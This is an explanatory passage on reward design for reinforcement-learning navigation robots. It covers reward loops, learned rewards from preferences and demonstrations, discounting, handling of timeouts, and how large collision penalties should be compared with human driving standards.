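Morad and colleagues gave their agent memory using an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next, so that it would revisit fewer places and remember a target that had gone out of view. Their exploration reward also requires memory, since whether a place is new depends on where the agent has already been. The argument about repeated states still applies to the robot's position and memory together, so the robot can get stuck in a loop if both repeat.

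### Diagnosing a loop from a log

An engineer can diagnose a loop by finding two moments in the log when the robot had the same position and heading and nothing around it had changed. If S is the discounted sum of the rewards between those moments and L is the number of steps, the value of going round forever is S/(1 − γᴸ). The engineer can then compare this with the discounted sum of rewards for a safe trip to the goal from the same state. If the agent has never completed such a trip, a person or a conventional planner can drive the robot to record one.

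Here are the three examples at γ = 0.99, with a goal reward of 1 in each. The corridor robot has no other rewards.

| Loop | Value if repeated forever | Safe trip from the same state | The agent's own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttling a metre from the goal | about 5 | 1.1 | never goes in |
| Spinning, without the exploration reward | 0 | about 0.7 for 50 steps | below 0 for a beginner |
| Bouncing at the end of the corridor | 0 | 1 | succeeds from the other half |

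For the shuttling robot, the first two figures settle the matter. The loop outscores the trip, so the reward is at fault.

The other two robots both earn 0 on every lap, so a log of the loop alone isn't enough to tell them apart. We also need to know what happened when the agent left such states on other occasions. If those attempts often ended in collisions and earned less on average than the loop, the agent is probably avoiding risk, and the training history should show collisions falling as timeouts rise. If its attempts from nearby states mostly succeed, the policy more likely has a gap in this particular spot.

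Moving the robot a metre, or turning random action choice back on, can help separate these two cases. A lost robot will often then finish, while a robot that is avoiding collisions will tend to resume its loop wherever it is put down. The test can mislead if the lost robot returns to its loop from anywhere in a wide area.

Even when the robot is clearly avoiding risk, whether the reward is at fault depends on whether the best driving the robot could learn has a collision risk above p*.

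### Rewards learned from preferences

OpenAI suggested in its post about the boat that engineers could avoid such mistakes by having agents learn from demonstrations or human feedback. It speculated that a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. But agents can also gain reward by looping when the rewards are learned from people.

A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer and fit the function to their answers. This normally assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the second shows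 a car escaping the same kind of crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because only the scrape has been penalised so far, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge decisions but the software treats their judgements as comparisons of total reward. The software then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others. Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward would do no harm, because always taking the best action would total 0 and no other policy could total more.

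Errors in approximating the intended reward can cause loops. The two clips in a comparison have the same number of steps, so adding 0.1 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether the learned reward is 0.1 too high or too low throughout. If a ten-step loop should total −0.5, an extra 0.1 per step raises its total to +0.5, and without discounting an agent can earn unlimited reward by repeating it.

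Knox and colleagues inferred that the loop with the highest total reward determines whether the best policy under the learned reward ends the episode. If that loop's total is positive, the best policy never ends the episode. If it is negative, so is the total for every other loop, and the best policy always ends the episode, because the total reward would fall without limit if the agent continued forever. For a task without discounting or chance, this follows directly from adding up the reward over repeated loops.

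They tested its practical consequences in 90 small grid worlds. They did 1080 runs, covering every combination of world, number of preferences (10, 100 or 1000), clip length (one or two steps), and choices with or without noise. In each run they compared two policies. One maximised the sum of the learned rewards, and the other took the highest-scoring action at each step, which an added constant can't affect. The policies performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop predicted which would do better. In the other two, both policies were close to optimal.

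That is strong evidence about the direction of the effect, but weaker evidence about how often it matters. The two policies performed equally well in 93% of the runs, although the paper concludes that the method frequently introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode. The preferences also came from a program that followed the assumed model of judgement, not from people. The tasks had no discounting, and Knox and colleagues expect discounting to weaken the effect. With discounting, a positive loop is worth only S/(1 − γᴸ), and a large enough reward for finishing can exceed that value. It was still unknown what determines the sign of the best loop, so a designer has to calculate the sign for each learned reward.

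The 2022 paper proves that even if people do compare totals, unlimited preferences from them may fail to identify the right reward when trajectories can differ in length.

The 2023 paper partly fixes this by letting clips run past the end of the episode, with the agent staying in an ended state that gives zero reward. A clip whose episode ends early then receives the unwanted constant fewer times than one whose episode continues, so people's choices contain some information about the constant. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the learned value of the best action closer to the correct value of 0, but not all the way. The effect on performance is harder to judge because the paper's text and one of its captions contradict each other about which of the two policies benefited.

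*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a third model of how people choose, in which they add their estimate of the reward still to come to each clip's total reward. Under the model's assumptions, software can recover a suitable reward even from people with false beliefs, for example about whether a path is a dead end. The paper's theorem covers trajectories that never end, where adding a constant to each step's reward changes no comparison. In navigation, arriving usually stops the rewards, so the theorem alone doesn't settle how an agent trained on such a reward would behave.

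### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations has a similar weakness. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent earns more reward the more its steps resemble the expert's.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that two common formulas for this reward have a fixed sign. Once the episode ends, the reward is zero, usually by default. With −log(1 − D), which is never negative, continuing always earns at least as much as stopping, so the agent has reason to loop or dawdle near states that the expert visited. With log D, which is never positive, the agent does best to end the episode quickly.

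One example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives the agent about 0.30 for each step from 1 to 2, nothing for the step back, which the expert never takes, and 0.48 for the step to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the route with the loop earns 1.06. The direct route would earn more only if the reward for going from 1 to 2 were below about 0.01.

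The example shows that copying the expert exactly is not the best policy under this reward. It doesn't prove that training ends in an endless loop, because the rewards change as the agent changes. If the agent stopped going to the goal altogether, only the expert would take the step to the goal, so the reward for that step would rise until finishing was again better than looping.

The negative formula gives an imitation agent the same reason to crash as a step penalty does, because ending the episode stops the negative rewards. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it has the same problem early in training. The discriminator can then easily tell the agent from the expert, so nearly every step has a negative reward. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert. For a robot among obstacles,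 a collision may be the fastest way to do that.

A reward with a fixed sign can also make a method look better than it is. If the task is only to stay upright, an always-positive reward encourages the right behaviour even if the discriminator has learned nothing useful. Good results on such tasks are therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned from the demonstrations.

Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by treating the ended state as one in which the agent remains forever and learning a reward for it as for any other state. Suppose the discriminator can't distinguish the expert's ended state from the agent's and gives it a reward of 0.30 per step. Finishing then adds 0.99 × 0.30/0.01, or about 30, to the agent's return, while looping between states 1 and 2 forever yields about 15, so the agent no longer gains by delaying.

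Later work found drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that engineers have to modify each environment to add the extra state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that one version of the method needed more training data than the original, and argues that it can't handle tasks with several kinds of ending, only some of which count as success.

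Navigation is such a task, since both arriving and crashing can end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues represent every ended state identically, with a marker set to one and zeros for everything else. The robot would therefore collect the same 0.30 per step after a crash as after an arrival, and would lose little more than the reward for the crashing step. Separate markers for arrivals and collisions should fix this, because expert demonstrations contain few collisions and the discriminator could learn to give the state after a crash almost no reward.

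## Short-sightedness: discounting, delay and rewards that are never found

With γ at 0.99, a goal reward of 1 is worth 0.37 to a robot 100 steps away and 0.007 to a robot 500 steps away. Even from 500 steps away, heading for the goal is better than standing still, which earns 0. But discounting can change the best policy when the robot has to choose between the goal and a nearer reward. A bonus of 0.01 on the next step is worth more than the goal reward 500 steps away, so if the robot can't have both, the best policy is to take the bonus.

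A distant goal is also harder to learn about. From 500 steps away, one step towards the goal raises the discounted goal reward by less than 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the last step before the goal. A neural network whose value estimates are off by 0.001 can't reliably rank a step forwards above a step backwards at that distance. The robot may then wander, even though driving straight to the goal is the best policy.

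### How far ahead an agent looks

Engineers often summarise γ by the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for a γ of 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1000 for 0.999. It equals the discounted sum of a reward of 1 received at every step forever, so it is roughly the number of future steps that count.

Rewards beyond the horizon still count a little. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a bound under which an estimate that ignores all rewards after n steps misses at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward per step. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 37% of the largest possible discounted total at n = 100 and first falls below 1% at n = 459.

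The horizon in seconds depends on the length of a time step. With RUMOR's time steps of 0.2 seconds, 100 steps last 20 seconds, and the robot can cover 14 metres in that time at top speed. For a legged robot that adjusts its joints 50 times a second, 100 time steps last only two seconds, and a 20-second horizon would need a γ of about 0.999. Copying γ from one robot to another can therefore change the horizon tenfold.

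### When a shortcut is worth the risk

Discounting makes late arrival worth less, which gives the robot a reason to hurry and therefore to take risks. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal in n steps but has a probability p of ending in a collision instead. A safe detour takes Δ steps longer. With no step cost, the two are worth

shortcut = γⁿ[(1 − p)G − pC]

detour = γ^(n+Δ) G

Dividing both by γⁿG and rearranging shows that the shortcut is better when

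p < (1 − γ^Δ)/(1 + C/G)

The table gives the highest collision risk that is worth taking to save 5, 20 or 100 steps.

| γ | C ÷ G | 5 steps saved | 20 steps saved | 100 steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 33% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| 0.999 | 9 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The first row uses the discount factor and penalty ratio of Chen and colleagues' crowd robot. Their discount factor applies per metre, so the 70% is the risk worth taking to avoid a 20-metre detour, which is a long way around a group of people.

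As the detour gets longer, the acceptable risk rises towards 1/(1 + C/G). This is the break-even risk p* for a reward without a step cost, because an endless detour is the same as never finishing. With a step cost, the same algebra gives a limit of p*(1 − γ^Δ).

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the robot choose its route more carefully, but also stops it from waiting when every route is dangerous. With G = 1, C = 9 and c = 0.01, it chooses more carefully because the highest risk worth taking to save 20 steps falls from 3.6% to 2.2%. It stops waiting because p* rises above 100%, as calculated earlier.

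### When delay is free

With γ at 1 and no step cost, the formula gives a limit of zero, so no saving of time justifies any risk. But delay doesn't reduce G either, so a robot that circles a pillar fifty times before driving to the goal earns the same G as one that goes straight there. Both policies are optimal, and the training objective doesn't favour the direct one. A time limit only requires the robot to stop circling early enough to arrive.

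When γ is just below 1, a direct route is worth only slightly more than a longer one. At 0.9999, wasting 100 steps loses about 1% of G, a difference that training noise can easily obscure. So a robot may loop before reaching the goal even though the loop earns nothing, avoids no collision and isn't caused by the robot getting lost.

### When delay pays

Discounting shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so a robot can gain by putting off a penalty. Under the standard reward, however, the best policy starts a trip with positive value at once. If the robot waits w steps and then does what it would have done anyway, discounting multiplies the value of the whole trip by γʷ, which makes a positive value smaller.

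If the reward for being at the goal instead comes at a fixed time, waiting does not change its discounted value and reduces only the discounted penalties incurred on the way.

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot had six seconds to reach a target one to five metres away. Its task reward depended on how close it was to the target and was available only during the last second, while penalties for motor torque, collisions, abrupt actions and hard footfalls applied throughout.

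The late reward is meant to avoid a different kind of short-sightedness. A robot rewarded throughout for being close to its goal earns the most by rushing, and it loses reward whenever it slows down or takes a detour. In simulation, a robot trained this way for comparison could not get around obstacles reliably, and the widest gap it could cross with 95% success was 0.65 m. With the late reward, the robot got around obstacles 0.85 m long and crossed gaps of 1.2 m, both with 95% success.

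However, the policy learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose the robot has 250 steps to cover a fixed distance, and the penalty on each step is the square of its speed. Walking steadily at speed 1 gives a total penalty of 250, while standing still for 125 steps and then running at speed 2 gives 500. But at γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties are about 92 for walking and 81 for waiting and running, so the wasteful sprint has the higher return.

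Their solution was a further penalty whenever the robot moved at less than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 m from the target. This discourages standing still but does not remove the cause. A robot could presumably still gain by creeping along at just over 0.1 m/s and speeding up later.

The late reward was also hard to find early in training, so the robot at first earned an extra reward for moving towards the target. Rudin and colleagues removed this extra reward once the task reward reached half its maximum. Keeping it would have discouraged detours again.

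Later designs kept the late reward but handled time in different ways. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) trains one policy to choose the route and others to carry out the movements. The movement policies earn reward for their position during the last second, and the route policy earns reward only when time runs out. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) adds a constant penalty on every step until the robot is close to the target. The penalty still applies when the robot creeps, but because it adds up with each step, it also makes risky shortcuts more attractive. *Agile But Safe* (2024), which aims for high speed, rewards speed directly and penalises standing still far from the goal while facing the wrong way.

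*Reinforcement Learning with Data Bootstrapping for Dynamic Subgoal Pursuit* (2025) gives a humanoid robot a goal reward that decays exponentially with the number of steps taken. The penalty for a collision or fall does not decay, so the longer the trip has lasted, the less risk is worth taking to finish it. A lower γ would not have this effect because discounting shrinks the reward and the penalty equally.

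Penalties for standing still remain in use. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) penalises a maze-exploring legged robot for stalling. In *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026), a four-legged robot earns 400 for reaching the goal and loses 50 for getting stuck, but only 10 for hitting something with its body. All three end the episode, so ignoring the smaller rewards along the way, a robot that can't get through loses less by hitting something than by getting stuck.

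### Rewards the agent never finds

An agent learns about the goal reward only by reaching the goal. Suppose an untrained robot moves one step forwards or backwards at random in a long corridor, and each episode lasts 100 steps. It reaches a goal 20 steps away in about 1 episode in 22, and a goal 40 steps away in about 1 in 18,000.

Until the robot first reaches the goal, its data consist of collisions and uneventful steps. The best policy on that evidence is to avoid collisions, and standing still does this perfectly. Raising γ or G wouldn't fix this apparent short-sightedness, because the data contain no goal reward. If the training log shows that hardly any episodes reached the goal, exploration has failed, and adjusting γ is premature.

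*Confidence-Controlled Exploration* (Patel, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2023) tried to improve learning without changing the reward, by varying the number of steps a wheeled robot takes between updates of its policy. While the policy is still very random, a short run of steps gives a fair sample of its behaviour, so the policy is updated often. As the policy becomes more predictable, the runs get longer, here growing from 180 or 200 steps to 300. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 100 simulated trials, after at most 60,000 steps of training.

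| Steps between updates | Even ground | Uneven ground |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 200 | 32% | 8% |
| Fixed at 300 | 65% | 31% |
| Fixed at 300, with a bonus for random behaviour | 58% | 28% |
| Growing to 300 | 84% | 72% |

On even ground, the first two policies and the last had the same reward, so the differences between them come from learning. Even when the fixed-length policies reached the goal, 10 metres away, their paths contained several loops and averaged 19 to 26 metres, compared with 11.6 metres for the new method. In ten trials on each terrain with a real robot, the new method succeeded 80% of the time on one and 70% on the other, while the fixed-length policies succeeded 10% to 50% of the time.

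This is good evidence that unfinished learning can produce loops, but it is little help in understanding collisions, because the training grounds had no obstacles. The reward was also less sparse than Patel and colleagues suggest. The robot earned reward on every step when it faced within 60 degrees of the goal. A looping robot does this for part of each lap, so the reward may have encouraged some of the loops. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed-length policies could improve with more training. In a further test in mazes, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, their method improved training in the medium-sized maze but not in the large one. They attribute the lack of improvement to the large maze's many bottlenecks.

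*Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (Luo and Cai, 2025) compares several kinds of extra reward in simulated mazes, with a penalty for hitting obstacles and a large reward for reaching the goal. Policies trained with rewards for surprising or unfamiliar situations had a success rate of 0%, as did those trained with a reward based on distance, which can lead a robot into walls. Luo and Cai's own method first builds a map of possible routes, then gives a small reward whenever the robot gets closer to the goal along those routes than it has been before in that episode. This raised the success rate to nearly 100%, which shows that the robots could have reached the goal in the other cases too and that the failures came from learning. But the method needs a map, and Luo and Cai have not tested it on real robots.

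Changing the policy that training starts from can also show that learning is at fault. In *Parkour in the Wild* (2025), a four-legged robot had to climb down from a platform onto stepping stones. Training from scratch produced no workable solution. A policy already trained on other terrains succeeded 54% of the time before any training on this one, and 92% afterwards.

*TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes mazes with hidden traps that the agent can never leave and that carry no penalty, so falling into a trap earns the same as wandering without finding the goal. The method learns a reward from both successful and failed attempts, treating the last states of a failed attempt as the ones most likely to be traps. In the harder of two trap mazes, it had an average return of 201, compared with 114 for the best of six alternatives. However, it began with 35 successful demonstrations,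 so the agent did not have to discover the goal by itself.

When there are no demonstrations to learn from, designers often encourage the robot to cover new ground. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) penalises a robot for coming within a metre of places it has already visited. *GLST* (2026), a navigation system for a four-legged robot, has a reward with a similar purpose. Removing that reward raised the share of simulated trips that timed out from 10% to 19%, and from 20% to 31% on longer routes.

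### How time limits distort learned values

A time limit can make an agent short-sighted even if γ is high. Most training algorithms keep an estimate of each state's value, meaning the return that the agent can expect from there. After each step, the software moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

This is called *bootstrapping*, because one estimate helps to correct another. At a terminal state, such as the goal, the software leaves out the second term. If it also does this at a timeout, it learns that the robot could have earned nothing more from there, even if the goal was just ahead.

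On other visits to the same state, time doesn't run out and the software includes the second term, so the estimate settles at an average of the two. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and a visit to any state is equally likely to happen at any step. One visit in 100 then ends in a timeout, so on average the software multiplies the next state's value by 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The effective horizon falls from 100 steps to 50. With C/G at 0.25, the risk that seems worth taking to save 20 steps rises from 14.6% to 26%, although the designer has changed neither γ nor the rewards.

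Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem in a small grid. One corner had a reward of 50 and the opposite corner a reward of 20, each move lost 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. They trained three agents:

- The standard agent could not observe the time and treated timeouts as endings. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.
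- The second agent also observed how many steps remained. It stayed put when it could not reach a goal in time.
- The third agent could not observe the time but bootstrapped at timeouts. It always headed for the goal worth 50.

The second agent's policy is right if the deadline is part of the task, but in navigation the time limit usually exists only to make training practical, and in that case the third agent's policy is right.

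Showing the agent how much time is left also affects how much risk it takes. In another example from Pardo and colleagues, a car in a queue must reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue moves it forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80%, but has a 10% chance of a collision. Suppose the exit is one place ahead and two steps remain. Staying in the queue first, then overtaking on the last step if necessary, succeeds 90% of the time, while overtaking immediately succeeds at most 88% of the time. With one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for staying in the queue.

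An agent can learn to make this switch only if it observes the clock. Otherwise, it has to behave the same way at a given position whatever the time. If the deadline exists only in training, though, a robot that observes the clock learns to gamble needlessly at the last moment. Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged hopper, which learned to dive forwards just before the time limit. When they bootstrapped at timeouts instead, a hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

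Rudin and colleagues gave their robot a real deadline by including the time remaining in each command. They therefore removed bootstrapping at the time limit, which made training more stable.

Bootstrapping at timeouts does not discourage looping. If the estimates are accurate, they give a loop its full value of S/(1 − γᴸ), as if the robot could circle forever, even though every training episode is cut short. Bootstrapping also doesn't help a robot that has never reached the goal, because no estimate yet includes any goal reward.

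Programmers have often handled timeouts wrongly. Gym, a widely used software library for training environments, used to report the end of an episode with a single signal, "done". Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the library now has separate signals for true endings and for interruptions such as timeouts. In July 2022, the foundation checked the top four search results for DQN tutorials (DQN is a standard algorithm) and found only one that handled the difference correctly.

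Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* now tells users to bootstrap after an interruption but not after a true ending. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice, and *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines, implements the distinction. Training code can still ignore the interruption signal, so an engineer whose robot is unexpectedly hasty should check how the code treats timeouts before changing the reward.

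Other interruptions cause the same problem. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could trigger an emergency stop while an agent was refining an existing policy. When the software treated the stop as a true terminal state, the agent learned to avoid interventions even though the reward was fixed at zero during this training, and its success rate collapsed. The stop cut off everything the agent could still have earned, so it acted as a large, unintended penalty. Treating the stop as an interruption, with bootstrapping, removes this penalty.

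## How large a collision penalty should be

Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching the goal, with no step cost and no discounting. A beginner that collides on 40% of its trips averages 0.6 − 0.4C per trip, so it does better than standing still only if the collision penalty C is below 1.5. If the people who share the building would accept only one collision in 10,000 trips, C has to be 9,999 to make the break-even risk p* that low, and the beginner then averages about −4,000 per trip.

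A penalty mild enough for the beginner to keep practising is therefore thousands of times too mild for the finished robot. In general, moving beats standing still for a robot with collision risk q only if C is below G(1 − q)/q:

| Collision risk per trip | C must be below (G = 1) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |

### Penalties that stop a beginner from moving

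A negative average doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop moving. Training changes the policy in small steps, and the agent may learn to steer around obstacles before it learns to stay away from them altogether. The outcome depends largely on how often the agent succeeds during training.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, describe how a collision penalty can teach simulated cars to stay on the road but not to head for their goals. A car that acts at random is far more likely to hit the edge of the road than to reach its goal, so its value estimates can become too pessimistic. Most updates then lower the probability of actions such as accelerating. They recommend keeping the policy random enough early in training that some cars do reach their goals.

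Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, tested a harsher penalty directly, though on a simulated robot arm rather than a mobile robot. The arm had to press a button on a box. On each of 200 steps it earned 2.5 times the distance it had pushed the button down, plus up to 0.001 for keeping part of the arm near the button. It lost up to 0.2, depending on the force, for touching any other part of the box. Hovering next to the button for the whole episode therefore earned at most 0.2, and one hard knock against the box could cancel that.

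Braun and colleagues then raised the collision penalty and compared two training methods, with five random seeds for each. Each method trains five policies meant to press the button in different ways. The standard method, Domino, explores by varying individual actions. With the higher penalty, its policies avoided the object entirely and their returns were close to zero. The new method first runs an evolutionary search over whole movements, and half of its later training data comes from the best quarter of the movements it found. Its returns fell too, but all its policies pressed the button.

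Both methods had the same reward, so the second method's much higher returns show that avoiding the button was not the best policy. Domino had failed to learn the better policy because the harsh penalty made it so hard to reach. The experiment doesn't show at what size a penalty becomes too harsh, because Braun and colleagues describe the increase in the penalty only as significant.

There may be no single threshold, since the same penalty can apparently be too harsh for one way of exploring and acceptable for another. Even at the original penalty, a variant of Domino that explored by adding noise to the network's parameters hit the box so often that its final policies tended to leave the button alone.

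The same paper includes a navigation task in which the arm moves a rod past six cylinders. The reward formula subtracts 100 for touching a cylinder, but the software then clips the total for each step to between −1 and 2. A step in contact with a cylinder therefore scores at most 3 points less than the best possible step, so comparing published penalties without checking for clipping can be misleading. Even with the smaller effective penalty, most of Domino's policies took the safe routes around the whole group of cylinders, and in this task their caution did not prevent them from finishing.

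### The freezing robot problem in crowds

A robot that stands still in a crowd may instead have the freezing robot problem mentioned in the first section. Trautman and Krause described it in 2010 for planners that compute a path from predictions of where people will go, without reinforcement learning. The further ahead such a planner looks, the less certain each person's position becomes, until the possible positions fill the space ahead and no path looks safe. Predicting each person more accurately isn't enough, because a dense crowd often has no gap until people make room. Trautman and Krause therefore predicted how the people and the robot would adapt to each other.

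A robot can stop because its planner overestimates the collision risk p or because a harsh penalty lowers the break-even risk p*. An engineer can try to tell which is the cause by removing the people and leaving the furniture. A robot that stopped because of its predictions should then drive normally, while one that never learned to move because of the penalty will probably stay still. Lowering the penalty might get both moving, but the first would still overestimate the risk and would move only because collisions were penalised less.

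### The penalty that human standards imply

To find the penalty for a target risk of one collision in N trips, set p* = (G + K)/(G + C) equal to 1/N. This gives

C = (N − 1)G + NK

where K is again the discounted cost of looping forever. Without a step cost, K is zero and C is (N − 1)G, hence the 9,999 for one in 10,000. With a step cost of 0.01 and γ at 0.99, K is 1 and the required penalty doubles to 19,999.

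Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States as a whole, and one crash per 24,800 km in more difficult settings such as San Francisco. For 10 km trips, that is one crash in 80,000 trips and one in 2,480. Without a step cost, the penalty would have to be 79,999 or 2,479 times the goal reward. The highest ratio among the navigation rewards tabulated in the first section was 2.

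These figures are probably stricter than necessary. They describe the average trip, while p* is the risk at which a driver should refuse to set out, as some people do in a snowstorm. People presumably tolerate more than the average risk before they cancel a trip. Accounting for this might lower the required penalty by a factor of ten or even a hundred, but it would still be far above 2.

A large penalty also discourages risky shortcuts. When C is 9,999 times G and γ is 0.99, saving 20 steps justifies a collision risk of at most one in 55,000, according to the shortcut formula in the previous section.

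Such a large penalty makes returns extremely noisy. With C at 9,999, a robot that collides on one trip in 10,000 earns 1 on almost every trip and loses 9,999 on the rest, so its return averages 0 with a standard deviation of 100. Estimating that average to within 0.1 (one standard error) takes about a million trips, compared with about 150 for the beginner with C at 1.5. Dividing all the rewards by 9,999 doesn't help, because it shrinks the goal reward along with the noise. This noise is one reason to limit collision risk with a separate constraint, which a later section covers.

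### An audit of driving rewards

The 2021 audit of driving rewards by Knox and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to compare published collision penalties with human standards. It covers 19 papers, ten of them in detail. The nine rewards it scores date from 2017 to 2020, so it is evidence about past practice.

The method, introduced earlier, finds the probability of success p at which a gamble between a successful trip and a crash halfway is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

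return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

Knox and colleagues call this p the *indifference point*. The break-even collision risk is 1 − p. They ignore discounting because, they argue, designers of such tasks use it to help training, not to define good driving.

To compare the result with human drivers, they convert it to a distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip itself covers half the route, so

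km per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length

If the success rate p is 0.25 and each trip is 1 km long, there is one successful trip for every three crashes, or a third of a kilometre per crash. Adding half a kilometre for the distance covered before each crash gives 0.83 km per collision.

For seven of the nine rewards this calculation isn't possible, because the car that crashes halfway outscores the parked one. One of these rewards, which came with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car cancels a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The car also loses 2 points if it leaves its lane completely. On a 1 km trip, crashing halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores 0.

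Another reward, from 2020, subtracts 50 for a collision and 50 for running out of time. It also penalises driving below the desired speed, and a parked car loses far more from this penalty than from the timeout. The audit estimates that a car earns −3,711 if it stays parked for the full six minutes and 175 if it crashes halfway.

Under the two remaining rewards, a parked car scores between one that arrives and one that collides. The intersection reward discussed earlier, with 1 for getting across and −10 for a collision, has an indifference point of 0.835, or a collision risk of 16.5%. This is slightly below the 18% calculated earlier because the car now times out after 20 seconds. The trip is about 20 m long, so the car could collide once every 110 m on average and still score as well as a parked one.

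The strictest reward belongs to LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving through crowds. Staying parked earns −120, a successful trip about −31 and a crash about −2,342, so p is 0.96. With 40 m trips, this works out at roughly one collision per kilometre. (The audit prints −515.71 for the crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but its value of p is correct.)

For a human comparison, Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. This gives about 2,000 km per collision for a drunk teenager, compared with about 75,000 km for a sober one. Even the strictest reward allows 2,000 times as many crashes as the estimate for the drunk teenager.

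Society forbids the first kind of driving and permits the second, so the acceptable risk should lie between the two. For a 10 km trip without a step cost, that puts C between about 200 and 7,500 times G. This range is wide and rests on rough estimates, but it is a more defensible starting point than a penalty copied from another paper.

LeTS-Drive's cars average 1.35 m/s, a walking pace, so the audit's comparison of their collisions with police-reported crashes is a little unfair to LeTS-Drive.

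The paper's eight "sanity checks" include comparing the crashed car with the parked one and calculating indifference points. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Problem it looks for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the eight examined closely discussed such a guarantee |
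| Preference order | A worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows too many crashes | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Trained policies misbehave in a way that earns reward | No blatant cases; one racing car stuck to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits something that matters | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same harm | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
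| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until training works | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Readers can't reconstruct the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The trial-and-error result may explain the low collision penalties. If designers adjust the weights until an agent learns to drive in a reasonable time, they tend to settle on a penalty low enough that an untrained agent can still learn despite its collisions. The audit doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the figures in the table at the start of this section.

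### Raising the penalty during training

Knox and colleagues say the collision penalty can start small and rise during training. This is their reply to anyone who objects to the audit on the grounds that a realistic penalty would stop the car from learning at all.

They treat the early leniency as temporary shaping. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the true reward again determines the best policy.

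The table at the start of this section gives a rough schedule. With G at 1, the penalty should stay below 9 until the robot collides on fewer than 10% of its trips, and below 99 until it collides on fewer than 1%. Raising the penalty too quickly may make the robot stop moving and never improve, while raising it too slowly gives the robot longer to practise dangerous shortcuts that it later has to unlearn. The last stages are also slow, because a robot that collides once in 1,000 trips gets very little practice at avoiding collisions. Knox and colleagues propose this approach but do not test it, and they leave later work to show that strict rewards are practical.

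Their other suggestion, starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, has more support, because the button-pressing arm learned under a harsh penalty once it had good movements to learn from.

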